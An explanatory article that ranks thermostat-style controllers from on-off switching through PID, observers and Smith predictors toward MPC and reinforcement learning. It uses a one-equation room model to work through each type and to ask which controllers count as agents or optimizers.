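# From on-off thermostats to model predictive control and reinforcement learning: controllers in order of complexity, and which of them count as optimizers or agents

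## Controllers, plants and the five types in the series

A controller is a device or program that uses a measurement to set an input to a piece of equipment. A household thermostat, for example, reads the air temperature and switches a furnace on or off. Control engineers have developed a series of increasingly complex controller types, usually ordered as on-off switches, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops, adaptive controllers, model predictive control and reinforcement learning.

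Philosophers and AI researchers who try to define "agent" or "optimizer" often discuss the thermostat, and they disagree about whether it qualifies. Each later type of controller in the series adds a mechanism that the thermostat lacks, so comparing the types can show which mechanisms a given definition depends on.

### The control loop

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* starts with a house and the furnace that heats it, which together make up the plant. A sensor measures the temperature. The setpoint is the value the controller is meant to hold, and the error is the setpoint minus the measured value. Weather, wind and open doors also change the temperature, and engineers call these disturbances. The control law is the rule that determines the controller's next output from what it has measured and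 stored. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a policy.

Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define feedback as a connection between two systems in which each influences the other. With a thermostat, the heater changes the room's temperature and the temperature affects when the heater runs, so the two form a closed loop. A heater on a timer runs in open loop because nothing about the room affects it.

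The textbook chapter calculates how much a car's cruise control benefits from closing the loop. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph on level ground, a 1% hill slows the car by 5 mph. When the controller instead sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error, the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph.

The loop regulates the measurement, which can differ from the quantity people care about. A thermostat near a lit fireplace can hold its own reading at 68 °F while the study gets very cold. The same chapter retells an old story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, and whose supervisor found him or her holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

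### A room in one equation

One example will serve for all five types. A controller checks a room every 10 minutes and sets the heater power u, which can be anything from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The room then obeys

next temperature = 0.9 × current temperature + 0.1 × outside temperature + 3u

At each step, the room cools by a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the heater can add up to 3 °C. The outdoor temperature is 5 °C and the target is 20 °C.

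At 20 °C the room is 15 degrees warmer than outside, so it loses 1.5 °C per step. Half power (u = 0.5) replaces exactly that much, so the room stays at 20 °C: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 18 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 20. At full power the room warms until it loses 3 °C per step, which happens when it is 30 degrees warmer than outside, so it settles at 35 °C. In general, the room settles at the outside temperature plus 30u, but it warms slowly. Starting at 5 °C with the heater at full power, it reaches about 19.1 °C after an hour and passes 20 °C during the next ten minutes.

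The equation also shows that half power holds the room at 20 °C for only one outside temperature. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C and u stays at 0.5, the room drifts down to 10 °C. Holding 20 °C would take u = 0.83. At −10 °C outside it takes full power, and on any colder day no controller can hold the target because the heater is already at its maximum.

The equation describes the room, and it holds even if the controller contains no version of it, as is the case with a simple thermostat.

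### Holding a setpoint and minimising a cost

The instruction "hold 20 °C" specifies a value, whereas a cost function is a formula for scoring outcomes, and the controller tries to make the score as small as possible. Suppose a household scores each step by adding the squared error to 60 times the heater power, where the 60 expresses how much it minds paying for heat. Keeping the room at 20 °C then scores 0 + 60 × 0.5 = 30 per step. Keeping it at 19 °C needs slightly less power (u = 0.467) and scores 1 + 28 = 29. At 18 °C the score is back to 30. The best steady temperature is therefore 19 °C, which nobody specified. If heat becomes twice as expensive, the 60 becomes 120 and the best temperature drops to 18 °C, while a controller with a setpoint of 20 °C would still hold 20 °C.

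The choice of formula determines much of a controller's behaviour. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) compares two predictive controllers with different objectives for the same kind of home heating system, because each objective trades off comfort and energy differently. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a cost.

The two kinds of instruction overlap. If the cost is only the squared error, it is lowest exactly at the setpoint, and an observer can truthfully describe any good thermostat as keeping that cost low. But the device itself may contain nothing that corresponds to the cost formula. Whether it does matters under some definitions of "optimizer" but not others.

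### The five types

An on-off controller has two outputs, u = 0 and u = 1. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is too warm, so the temperature cycles around 20 °C without settling there.

A PID controller can set any power between off and full. It computes the power from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

The numbers in a PID law normally stay as an engineer set them. An adaptive controller has a second process that revises such numbers during operation, so the control law can adjust to changes in the plant's behaviour, such as a room starting to leak more heat.

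Model predictive control (MPC) stores a plant model and a cost function. Every ten minutes, it takes a fresh measurement, computes a sequence of heater settings for the hours ahead, and applies only the first.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward and a learning procedure, and the program learns the control law by trial and error. It tries heater settings, in the room or in a simulator, and adjusts the law to favor those that led to more reward.

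### How widely industry uses each type

*Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey that the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control ran among its members in March 2018. Of the 77 members, 66 answered. Among the respondents, 91% said PID control had shown high impact in practice, 62% said so of MPC, and 18% said so of adaptive control. Asked about future impact, they put MPC first at 85%, with PID at 78% and adaptive control at 44%.

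The survey measured opinions about impact, not numbers of installations. Ratings of adaptive control varied with the respondent's background. Only 9% of respondents from process industries such as oil and chemicals rated its current impact high, compared with 29% of those from aerospace. Samad and colleagues suspect that some of the low ratings reflect ignorance, because several committee members knew of substantial applications of adaptive and other advanced methods. The survey did not cover on-off control or reinforcement learning.

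The nearest evidence on on-off control concerns rule-based control, a broader family of fixed if-then rules of which thermostat switching is the simplest. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that rule-based control remains the most common practical baseline in buildings because it is simple and fits existing automation systems. Hardware also helps explain why simple methods persist. Honeywell engineers told the committee article's lead author that, as late as 2012, several makers of digital thermostats were still using 8-bit processors in some products.

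PID dominates industrial process control. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says this is because PID works reasonably well in most applications, generally without a plant model, and has well-established tuning rules. The Society also describes MPC as the most successful of the advanced methods and places it above the PID loops, where it chooses the setpoints that they hold. So the later types in the series have mostly not replaced the earlier ones. A refinery can run MPC and PID at once. Commercial aircraft still fly on PID loops, with settings that change according to a schedule, partly because certifying anything newer takes so long.

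MPC has spread much less in buildings, although it can save a lot of energy. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* cites a field study in a residential building where a predictive controller used 26% to 49% less energy for heating and cooling than an on-off controller. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) attributes the slow adoption in part to the cost of commissioning. High-performance MPC needs a detailed model of each building and careful tuning, and reinforcement learning typically needs a lot of good data.

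Reinforcement learning is the newest type of controller in the series and still the rarest. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) examined 62 studies, about half of them on process control, and found that most had not gone beyond simulation. But some plants do use it. In 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller supplied by the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days straight. In March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller. This was the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual operation. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control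 of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. A second installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning programs directly control the removal of acid gas, according to Yokogawa (2025).

The ENEOS engineers had picked a column where operators were adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, and they deliberately left alone the loops that PID already handled well. Researchers often keep PID too. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes many projects that use learning to tune a PID controller or that build the PID formula into the learned policy.

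### Russell and Norvig's agent programs

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts agents into five classes in increasing order of complexity, which Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024) summarises from the 2003 edition. A simple reflex agent applies if-then rules to what it currently perceives. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of the state of the world, using stored knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do. A goal-based agent predicts the results of possible actions and picks one that leads to its goal. A utility-based agent also predicts results, but gives them graded scores so it can prefer one satisfactory outcome to another. A learning agent adds a component that modifies the rest in response to feedback.

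The two orders agree at the bottom and then come apart.

| Controller | Nearest agent program | Place in Russell and Norvig's order |
|---|---|---|
| On-off | Simple reflex | 1 |
| PID | Simple reflex, with some memory | 1 |
| Adaptive | Learning | 5 |
| Model predictive | Utility-based | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning during training; often simple reflex afterwards | 5, then 1 |

PID does not reach the second class because the running total of past errors it stores carries no information about how rooms cool or what heaters do. MPC fits the fourth class closely, since a cost function is a utility function with the sign reversed. (If its only task were to reach 20 °C by seven in the morning, it would fit the third.) Learning is harder to match because the textbook lists it fifth but allows a learning component to be added to a complete agent of any earlier class. Control engineers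 added it to simple control laws and called the result adaptive control, so learning comes before planning in the series of controllers and after it in the textbook. A reinforcement-learning controller whose training has ended may be a fixed rule that sets heater power from temperature, in which case it belongs in the same class as the thermostat.

The word "goal" is also used inconsistently. Dubberly Design Office maps the thermostat's loop onto Russell and Norvig's agent and labels the setpoint as its goal. In the textbook's scheme, goals enter only with the third class of agent, whose program checks the predicted result of an action against them, whereas a thermostat checks only the present reading against its setpoint. Someone who thinks comparing a present reading with a desired value is enough for having a goal will count far more devices as goal-directed than someone who requires the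 comparison to use a predicted result.

### Three questions about the series

Definitions of "agent" and "optimizer" rely on a small number of features. We can check each controller for three of them and see where each first appears in the series: an explicit model of the plant, meaning stored equations or parameters from which the controller can compute how the room will respond; a search over sequences of actions; and an objective that is learned rather than written down by a person.

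Whether a thermostat counts as an agent or an optimizer depends on which feature the definition requires. If sensing and acting toward a set value is enough, the thermostat is an agent, and so is every later controller in the series. The definition behind the term "mesa-optimizer" requires a search inside the system itself, which excludes the thermostat. People who discuss only the thermostat have little besides intuition to argue from, but comparing five controllers for the same room shows where each definition starts to apply and what has changed in the controller by that point.

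A controller can also have features from later in the series without the earlier ones. Some household thermostats now use a motion detector to learn, from when occupants come and go, what temperature to aim for and when. Such a thermostat may still only switch a furnace on and off, with no plant model or planning, even though part of its objective is learned.

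## On-off and PID control

### On-off switching

The on-off law for the room sets the heater power u to 1 if the reading is below 20 °C, and to 0 otherwise. Since the law cannot set the half power that would hold 20 °C, the temperature alternates between two values. From 19.2 °C, ten minutes of full heat bring the room to 0.9 × 19.2 + 0.5 + 3 = 20.8 °C. Ten minutes without heat then bring it back to 0.9 × 20.8 + 0.5 = 19.2 °C.

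The heater runs half the time, so the average power (0.5) and average temperature (20 °C) are both right, though partly by luck. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater runs for four steps out of five, the temperature swings between 17.7 and 20.2 °C, and the average drops to 19 °C.

These swings are wide because the controller takes a reading only every ten minutes. With a reading every minute, the same law would keep the room between 19.9 and 20.1 °C at the original outside temperature, but it would start the heater 720 times a day, and frequent starts wear out machinery. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds instead of one. The controller turns the heater on below 19.5 °C, turns it off above 20.5 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. The heater then runs for seven minutes and stays off for seven, which makes about 100 starts a day, and the temperature moves between about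 19.4 and 20.6 °C.

Commercial thermostats make the same trade-off. According to Google's *Why your Nest thermostat temperature and your home temperature can be different*, a Nest thermostat set to 21 °C starts the heating at about 20.5 °C and stops it at about 21.5 °C, to limit wear and save energy. It also keeps furnaces and boilers on or off for at least three minutes at a time, and heat pumps for at least five. Engineers often call the gap between the thresholds a dead zone or deadband. In a building with both heating and cooling, a dead zone can also mean a temperature range in which both stay off, so that they never work against each other.

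Hysteresis requires the controller to store one bit, which records whether the heater is on. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

In the electrical controllers of the 1920s, a moving pointer closed a circuit when it touched a contact on either side of the setpoint. The gap between the contacts created an unwanted dead zone, which manufacturers struggled to reduce. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID Controller*, reports that they claimed a dead zone of 1% of the instrument's full scale but normally achieved 10% to 15% at best. On a thermometer reading from 0 to 50 °C, 10% is five degrees. Bennett estimates that American industry bought more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them simple on-off devices. Over the same period, more and more engineers concluded that many processes needed something better.

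### Proportional control

A heater with intermediate settings makes it possible to avoid the cycling. Under proportional control, the power is a constant, called the gain, times the error. With a gain of 0.2,

u = 0.2 × (20 − T)

where T is the temperature reading. A room one degree too cold gets 20% power, and a room five or more degrees too cold gets full power.

This controller leaves the room at 17.9 °C. The room settles at the outside temperature plus 30u, so its final temperature has to satisfy

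T = 5 + 30 × 0.2 × (20 − T) = 125 − 6T

which gives 7T = 125 and T = 17.9. The reason is simple enough. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the law gives zero power and the room cools. It keeps cooling until the error is large enough to produce the power that balances the heat loss, and that happens 2.1 degrees below the setpoint, at u = 0.43. Engineers call this gap the offset or steady-state error. It changes with the weather: when it is −5 °C outside, the room settles at 16.4 °C.

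A higher gain K shrinks the offset, which is 15/(1 + 30K) degrees when it is 5 °C outside, but it also makes the room temperature less stable. Each step multiplies the temperature's distance from its settling point by 0.9 − 3K. With K = 0.2 the factor is 0.3, and the temperature approaches the settling point smoothly. With K = 0.5 the factor is −0.6, so the temperature overshoots at every step, though by less each time. Above K = 0.63 each swing is larger than the last until the heater reaches its limits. The offset at K = 0.63 is still 0.75 °C, so no usable gain removes it.

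Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, describe on-off control as proportional control with infinitely high gain and observe that it always oscillates. They treat setting the gain as a trade-off between offset and oscillation.

Another remedy is to add a constant: u = 0.2 × error + 0.5. The controller now supplies the holding power when the error is zero, so the room settles at exactly 20 °C. Early controllers had such a constant, called the reset, which operators had to keep adjusting by hand as conditions changed. At −5 °C outside, for example, a reset of 0.5 would leave the room at 18.6 °C.

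### The integral term

The integral term adjusts the reset automatically. The controller keeps a running sum of all the errors so far and adds a fraction of it to the output:

u = 0.2 × error + 0.05 × (sum of errors)

Each reading adds to the sum while the room is too cold and subtracts from it while the room is too warm, so the power gradually rises or falls. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero. The proportional term is then zero too, so the integral term supplies all the power. In the example room, the integral term settles at the holding power of 0.5, which corresponds to a sum of 10.

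Suppose the outside temperature now drops abruptly to −5 °C. The room cools to 18.9 °C over the next twenty minutes. The errors accumulate, the power rises, and the room returns to within half a degree of the setpoint within an hour and to within 0.1 °C after two hours. The integral term ends up at 0.83, the new holding power. The controller has no outdoor thermometer or weather data, but its stored sum has come to track the outside temperature. Whether that makes the sum a model is debatable.

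The result does not depend on the example's numbers. Åström and Murray show that if the output and the error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because a constant nonzero error would make the sum grow forever, so the output could not be constant. Their proof assumes nothing about the plant except that a steady state exists, and it holds for any gains that leave the loop stable. On a day when full power cannot hold 20 °C, the heater cannot reach such a steady state.

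The integral term responds to errors that may already be over, so a large integral gain makes the loop oscillate, but a very small one slows the return to the setpoint.

### The derivative term

The third term responds to how fast the error is changing. With all three terms, the law is

u = Kp × error + Ki × (sum of errors) + Kd × (latest error − previous error)

Here Kp, Ki and Kd are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. A continuous-time controller uses an integral instead of the sum and a derivative instead of the difference.

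Adding the derivative term makes the controller respond to a straight-line forecast of the error. Suppose Kp and Kd are both 0.2, and the error has fallen from 3 degrees to 2 since the last reading. The proportional term gives 0.4 and the derivative term gives −0.2, for a total of 0.2. A line through the last two errors reaches 1 degree at the next reading, and 0.2 × 1 is also 0.2. The two terms together therefore act as proportional control on the error forecast one step ahead, or Kd/Kp steps ahead in general. This reduces the heat while the room is still cold but warming quickly.

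The calculation uses no information about heaters or walls. Åström and Murray contrast it with more advanced controllers, which predict the plant's behavior from a mathematical model. The line also does not depend on the power the controller is about to apply.

Engineers arrived at the three terms in more than one way. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky analyzed how a good helmsman steers a ship and concluded that effective steering combines responses to the error, its integral and its derivative. According to Bennett, Taylor's engineers came across derivative action while trying to hold a stage of rayon manufacture at a constant temperature. The process turned lumps of cellulose into fluff, which insulated the thermometer, so the readings lagged behind the true temperature and proportional-plus-integral control oscillated. Ralph Clarridge remembered that he had once put a restriction in a controller's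 air line and that it had produced a large kick in the output when the setpoint changed. On March 20, 1935, the engineers tested the same restriction on the cellulose plant, and it worked. Taylor named the effect "pre-act".

Derivative action can improve control considerably. On Ziegler and Nichols's demonstration process, adding it (they called it "pre-act") and then readjusting the other two terms cut the largest deviation after a disturbance by 71% and halved the time the oscillation took to die out. Yet most industrial loops don't use derivative action. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, in which 94.4% of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three.

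One reason is that many plants do not need the derivative term. The textbook chapter *PID Control* explains that the other two terms are enough for any plant whose state is essentially one stored quantity, such as the level in a tank. The example room is such a plant because its equation contains only one temperature. A real room also has a radiator that takes time to warm up and a thermometer that lags behind the air, so the derivative term can help there.

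The other reason is noise. Suppose the room controller takes a reading every second and still extrapolates ten minutes ahead. If electrical noise makes two successive readings differ by 0.1 °C, the line through them rises or falls by 60 °C over ten minutes. With a proportional gain of 0.2, the derivative term changes by 12, or twelve times full power. Faster noise makes this worse. *PID Control* gives an example in which the noise oscillates ω times as fast as the useful signal, and the derivative multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by ω, so 1% noise at 100 times the signal's frequency becomes as large as the signal. Practical controllers therefore smooth the measurement or limit how strongly the derivative can respond to rapid changes. Many also take the derivative of the measurement instead of the error, because otherwise raising the setpoint would cause a spike in power.

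### Saturation and windup

The PID formula can give any number, but the heater accepts only values from 0 to 1, so it runs at full power whether the formula gives 2 or 3. Engineers call an actuator saturated when it is at its limit. While the heater is saturated, small changes in temperature don't affect its power, so the loop is open.

The integral term makes this worse, because the sum keeps growing while the heater is already at full power. Engineers call this integrator windup. If the controller with gains of 0.2 and 0.05 starts in a room at 5 °C, the room passes 20 °C after a little over an hour. By then the integral term has reached about 2.6, although holding the room at 20 °C takes only 0.5. The errors are now negative and the sum starts to fall, but the formula still gives more than 1, so the heater stays at full power for roughly another 40 minutes. The room peaks at 25.6 °C and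 returns to within a degree of the setpoint more than three hours after the start.

One fix is to stop adding to the sum whenever the output is at its limit and the error would push it past. With that rule, the example room comes within a degree of 20 °C after 80 minutes and never overshoots. A second method, back-calculation, feeds the difference between the requested and actual output back into the integral term, which keeps the request close to what the heater can deliver. If no sensor measures the actual output, the controller needs a small formula for the actuator's limits to calculate it.

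Åström and Murray simulate the same problem in a car's cruise control. The car meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. Twenty seconds later the car is back at the set speed, but the throttle stays fully open, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle. Back-calculation removes the overshoot. Makers of early controllers knew about windup and had devices to prevent it, but according to *PID Control* they often kept these devices as trade secrets, and engineers had to rediscover the problem when they began to program controllers on digital computers.

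### Choosing the gains

In 1939 Taylor introduced a PID controller that let users adjust all three settings in the field. There was no established method for choosing the settings, so the company set out to find one. This work led to the 1942 paper by Ziegler and Nichols, who wanted a procedure for engineers who didn't have time for the mathematics.

Their best-known recipe starts with a test on the running plant. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain until the plant oscillates with constant amplitude. The engineer then records this gain, called the ultimate or critical gain, and the period of the oscillation. For proportional control alone, Ziegler and Nichols recommend half the critical gain. With an integral term, they recommend a proportional gain of 0.45 times the critical gain, and an integral gain equal to that proportional gain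 times 1.2 divided by the period. With all three terms, the proportional gain rises to 0.6 times the critical gain, and the derivative term's forecast reaches an eighth of a period ahead.

For the example room, the critical gain is 0.63 and the period is two steps, so the two-term recipe gives a proportional gain of 0.285 and an integral gain of 0.17 per step. After the outside temperature drops to −5 °C, a controller with these gains brings the room back to within about 0.1 °C of the target in 40 minutes, compared with two hours for the lower gains of 0.2 and 0.05.

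The example makes the recipe look better than it is, because a room with only one temperature is easy to control. Ziegler and Nichols aimed for oscillations in which each wave is a quarter the size of the one before. In their Lund University lectures, *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström call the basic idea great and its execution poor. Two numbers describe a plant too crudely, and a loop whose oscillations die out so slowly has little margin for changes in the plant. Later rules generally use lower gains and more information about the plant.

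Pushing a chemical plant to the edge of instability by hand is also slow and somewhat alarming. Åström and Hägglund (1984), in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, describe a way to get the same two numbers automatically. The tuner temporarily replaces the PID law with an on-off switch, called a relay, and the plant starts to cycle as it does under a thermostat. The period of the cycle is close to the critical period. The critical gain follows from comparing the size of the relay's swings with the size of the plant's. In the example room, switching the heater moves the power 0.5 above and below its average, and the temperature moves 0.79 °C above and below 20 °C. Dividing 0.5 by 0.79 gives 0.63, which is the critical gain found earlier. (In a plant with continuous measurement, the formula includes an extra factor of 4/π, because the relay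 produces a square wave and the plant responds mostly to the smooth wave of the same period within it.)

The first industrial test of relay tuning was in 1982. In commercial versions, the user only has to press a button. The tuner then measures the noise, sets the relay's hysteresis accordingly, keeps the oscillation small, computes the gains and returns control to the PID law.

Many industrial loops have had no such attention. Bernhardsson and Åström cite a 1993 assessment of process plants in which about a quarter of the loops still ran on default settings, and operators had switched more than 30% of controllers to manual. Their lectures also record predictions that better methods would soon replace PID. At a 1989 conference on model predictive control, the two-term version was compared to driving a car by looking only in the rear-view mirror. But a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers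 in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

### A stored target without a cost function

The room's PID controller stores a setpoint, three gains, a running sum, the previous error and the heater's limits. At each step it subtracts the reading from the setpoint, multiplies, adds, and outputs the result. It does not predict the effects of different outputs, such as u = 0.4 and u = 0.5, and choose the better one. Even the derivative term is based on a single forecast, which the controller does not compare with any others.

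20 °C is the target because of how the rest of the control law uses the error. The error is not a score by itself, since nothing in the stored setpoint or the computed error makes smaller values better. If an installer reversed the sign of the gain, the controller would store the same 20 and compute the same error, but it would leave a cold room cold and overheat a hot one.

A cost function ranks any two outcomes, including two that both miss the target. For example, it determines whether ten minutes at 17 °C is worse than an hour at 19 °C, and whether half a degree is worth the extra gas. A PID controller has a target but no such ranking. It could hold the 19 °C that suited the cost-conscious household described earlier, but someone else would have to calculate that temperature and enter it.

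Engineers use cost functions when they choose gains. A common one adds up the absolute error over the whole response to a disturbance. Bernhardsson and Åström compare two sets of gains for the same test plant. Maximizing the integral gain gave a total of 3.0, and minimizing the total itself gave 2.2. The second controller came from an optimization, but it uses the same formula as the first with three different numbers, and it does not compute the total as it runs. On-off and proportional laws can also be exact solutions to optimization problems that someone solved in advance.

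A feedback device may even lack a stored target. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, which separates optimizers that compare options from controllers that simply act, notes that real thermostats represent the target temperature. But Demski adds that a similar device with many sensors and actuators could correct deviations without any one part representing the target. A greenhouse might have a heater whose output falls and a vent that opens wider as the air warms. The temperature settles where the two balance, and neither stores that temperature.

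Simple algebra can remove the target from the room's proportional law. Multiplying out 0.2 × (20 − T) gives 4 − 0.2T, which no longer contains the 20. The same law also equals 0.2 × (17.5 − T) + 0.5, which looks like a controller with a setpoint of 17.5 °C and a reset of 0.5. All three versions send the same power to the heater at every temperature, and the room settles at 17.9 °C, which appears in none of them. An integral term removes most of this ambiguity because its sum stops changing only at 20 °C, as long as the heater has enough power for the weather.

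## Models of the plant inside the controller

The room's PID controller stores a number that follows the weather, and an engineer chose its gains with the help of the room's equation. Yet nothing in the device can predict what an hour at full power would do to the temperature. Whether it "has a model" depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least five things:

- a stored quantity that tracks something in the world, such as the integral term that settles at the holding power
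- a model that the designer used and then left out of the device
- a model that runs alongside the plant to estimate or predict its state
- a model whose parameters the controller estimates for itself during operation
- a model that the controller uses to compare alternative actions

Some devices that engineers add to ordinary PID loops contain an explicit model of the plant. These devices come before adaptive controllers, which can estimate their own models, and model predictive controllers, which compare actions.

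### Tracking quantities and designers' models

When the outside temperature fell to −5 °C, the integral term settled at 0.833. Anyone who knows the room's equation can calculate the outside temperature from that value: 20 − 30 × 0.833 = −5. But the controller does not store the 30, and 0.833 has other possible causes. If it were still 5 °C outside and the heater had lost 40% of its strength, the integral term would settle at the same value.

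Some people would call the integral term a model anyway. A commenter on Richard Kennaway's essay *Without Models* proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the controller's state would help someone describe the environment more briefly. By that standard, the reading in the simplest thermostat is a model, but so is a wet coat by the door, because it carries information about the weather.

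Kennaway defines a model more narrowly in *Without Models*, as something containing quantities designed to relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the world do. Kennaway allows that the bend of a bimetallic strip is a trivial one-variable model of the temperature, but points out that a thermometer can contain the same strip without controlling anything. The thermostat works because of its rule for switching the heater, and that rule does not describe anything.

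PID gains may come from a real model. An engineer can calculate the room's critical gain of 0.63 from its equation, as (1 + 0.9)/3, and use it to set the gains. Only the gains go into the device, and the model cannot be recovered from them. A room with 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 2.37 in place of 3 would have the same critical gain and the same period, so the Ziegler–Nichols recipe would give it the same settings. Yet full power would warm that room less than 5 degrees above the outside temperature, compared with 30 degrees for the original.

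Some of Kennaway's critics replied that a thermostat succeeds only because its designer had a model. That model explains why the thermostat works well, but once installed, the thermostat runs on its rule alone.

### Observers and the Kalman filter

A state observer is a program that runs a copy of the plant's equation alongside the plant and uses sensor readings to correct its estimate of the plant's state. Suppose it estimates the room temperature at 19.0 °C and the heater runs at 0.6 for the next ten minutes. The observer first predicts a temperature of 0.9 × 19 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 = 19.4 °C. The thermometer then reads 19.9 °C. The observer moves its estimate toward the reading by, say, a fifth of the gap, and starts the next step from 19.5 °C.

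The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is an observer that calculates how far to correct its prediction toward each measurement. If the prediction is typically off by 0.1 °C and the thermometer by 0.2 °C, the squares of these errors are 0.01 and 0.04, and the filter corrects the prediction by 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth, of the gap between the two. With a noisier thermometer, the correction would be smaller. The filter also updates the prediction's uncertainty at every step, so the fraction can change over time.

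An observer can estimate quantities that no sensor measures. The equation multiplies the outside temperature by 0.1, so if it uses 5 °C when it is −5 °C outside, a prediction that starts from the correct room temperature will be 1 °C too warm. An observer that treats the outside temperature as a second unknown will use these errors to gradually correct its stored value from 5 °C to −5 °C.

This −5 and the integral term's 0.833 are both responses to the same cold weather, but the −5 is part of an equation that gives the next room temperature for any heater power. The −5 can still be wrong, because a heater weaker than the model assumes also makes the predictions too warm. An observer that can't adjust the heater strength in the model will adjust the weather term instead.

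The observer does not choose the heater power. A separate control law does that, using the estimate in place of the raw reading.

### A thermometer that reads 20 minutes late

Suppose the room's thermometer shows the temperature from 20 minutes ago. The room has been steady at 18 °C when the heater starts running at full power for 20 minutes. The equation gives 19.7 °C after ten minutes and 21.2 °C after twenty, but the thermometer still shows 18.0 °C. A PID controller with a setpoint of 20 °C therefore computes an error of +2 °C, although the room is already too warm.

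The derivative term cannot correct this. The last two readings were both 18.0, so a straight line through them forecasts 18.0. The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* explains that when there is a delay, the coming readings depend strongly on what the controller has already done, which extrapolating from past readings leaves out.

The delay lowers the critical gain from 0.63 to 0.22. The gains of 0.2 and 0.05, which worked well with a prompt thermometer, now make the loop unstable. Raising the setpoint from 18 to 20 °C eventually makes the temperature swing between about 16.5 and 23.5 °C.

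Otto Smith proposed a remedy in 1957, now called the Smith predictor. It keeps the PI law (PID without the derivative term) but gives it a corrected temperature. The program applies the real heater's settings to the room's equation and stores the last 20 minutes of results. In the example, the model's temperature is now 21.2 °C and was 18.0 °C twenty minutes ago, so the recent heating should have added 3.2 degrees. The predictor adds this to the delayed thermometer reading of 18.0 °C and passes 21.2 °C to the PI law, which cuts the power. The real thermometer still affects the result. If an open window had lowered the delayed reading to 17.5 °C, the PI law would have received 20.7 °C.

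When the equation is exact, the room responds to a new setpoint as if the thermometer had no delay. With the Smith predictor and gains of 0.2 and 0.05, the room goes from 18 to 20 °C in 20 minutes and then stays within a quarter of a degree. A PI controller without the predictor can also be stable if its gains are lower. The Ziegler–Nichols recipe now gives gains of 0.097 and 0.013, with which the temperature overshoots to 20.8 °C and takes 90 minutes to come within a quarter of a degree.

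The benefit can be larger when the delay is long compared with the plant's response time. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* simulates a process typical of chemical plants, with a delay of 94 seconds and a time constant of 40 seconds. A PI controller took about 600 seconds to settle, and higher gains soon made it unstable. MathWorks compares it to an impatient person in a shower who keeps turning the knob before the last change has affected the water temperature. With a Smith predictor, the proportional gain could rise from 0.05 to 0.57, and the process responded much faster, without overshoot.

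The Smith predictor helps less with disturbances. When the outside temperature drops to −5 °C, the room with the late thermometer and the predictor cools to 17.3 °C and takes 160 minutes to return to within half a degree of the setpoint. With the lower-gain PI controller, the room cools slightly further, to 16.9 °C, but takes only 110 minutes to recover. The predictor's equation still uses an outside temperature of 5 °C, so its estimate of the present room temperature stays too high for a long time.

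It is also sensitive to errors in the model. In examples from *Predictive Control*, a loop designed for a delay of twice the plant's time constant becomes unstable if the real delay is about 27% longer. With a delay of eight time constants, a 7% error is enough to make the loop unstable. The basic version also fails on plants that are unstable on their own.

Observers and Smith predictors both contain an explicit plant model, but they apply it only to the settings the heater has actually received. Neither runs the model with u = 0 and then with u = 1 to find which gives the better result. So explicit models come before search in the series, and a controller can have a model without using it to search.

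### Two theorems about regulators and models

Two well-known theorems seem to imply that every good controller must contain a model, including a thermostat. Both use "model" in a weaker sense.

Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains that a controller that tracks an outside signal perfectly, even when the plant's parameters vary, must use error feedback and contain a model of the dynamics that generate the signal. The integral term is the familiar example. Its running sum stays constant when the error is zero, just as a fixed setpoint or a steady outside temperature does. If the outside temperature instead fell by 1 °C every hour, the controller with an integral gain of 0.05 would leave the room 0.11 °C too cold. Removing that error would take a second running sum, which adds up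 the first.

The principle therefore requires a copy of how the outside signals change, which need not include anything about how heaters warm rooms. The principle also assumes perfect regulation, but an on-off thermostat never settles at its setpoint. Wonham leaves on-off ("bang-bang") control for later work. Even where the theorem applies, the model may contain very little. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that a controller and an environment with only one state each are trivially copies of each other, and that some systems reduce to this case.

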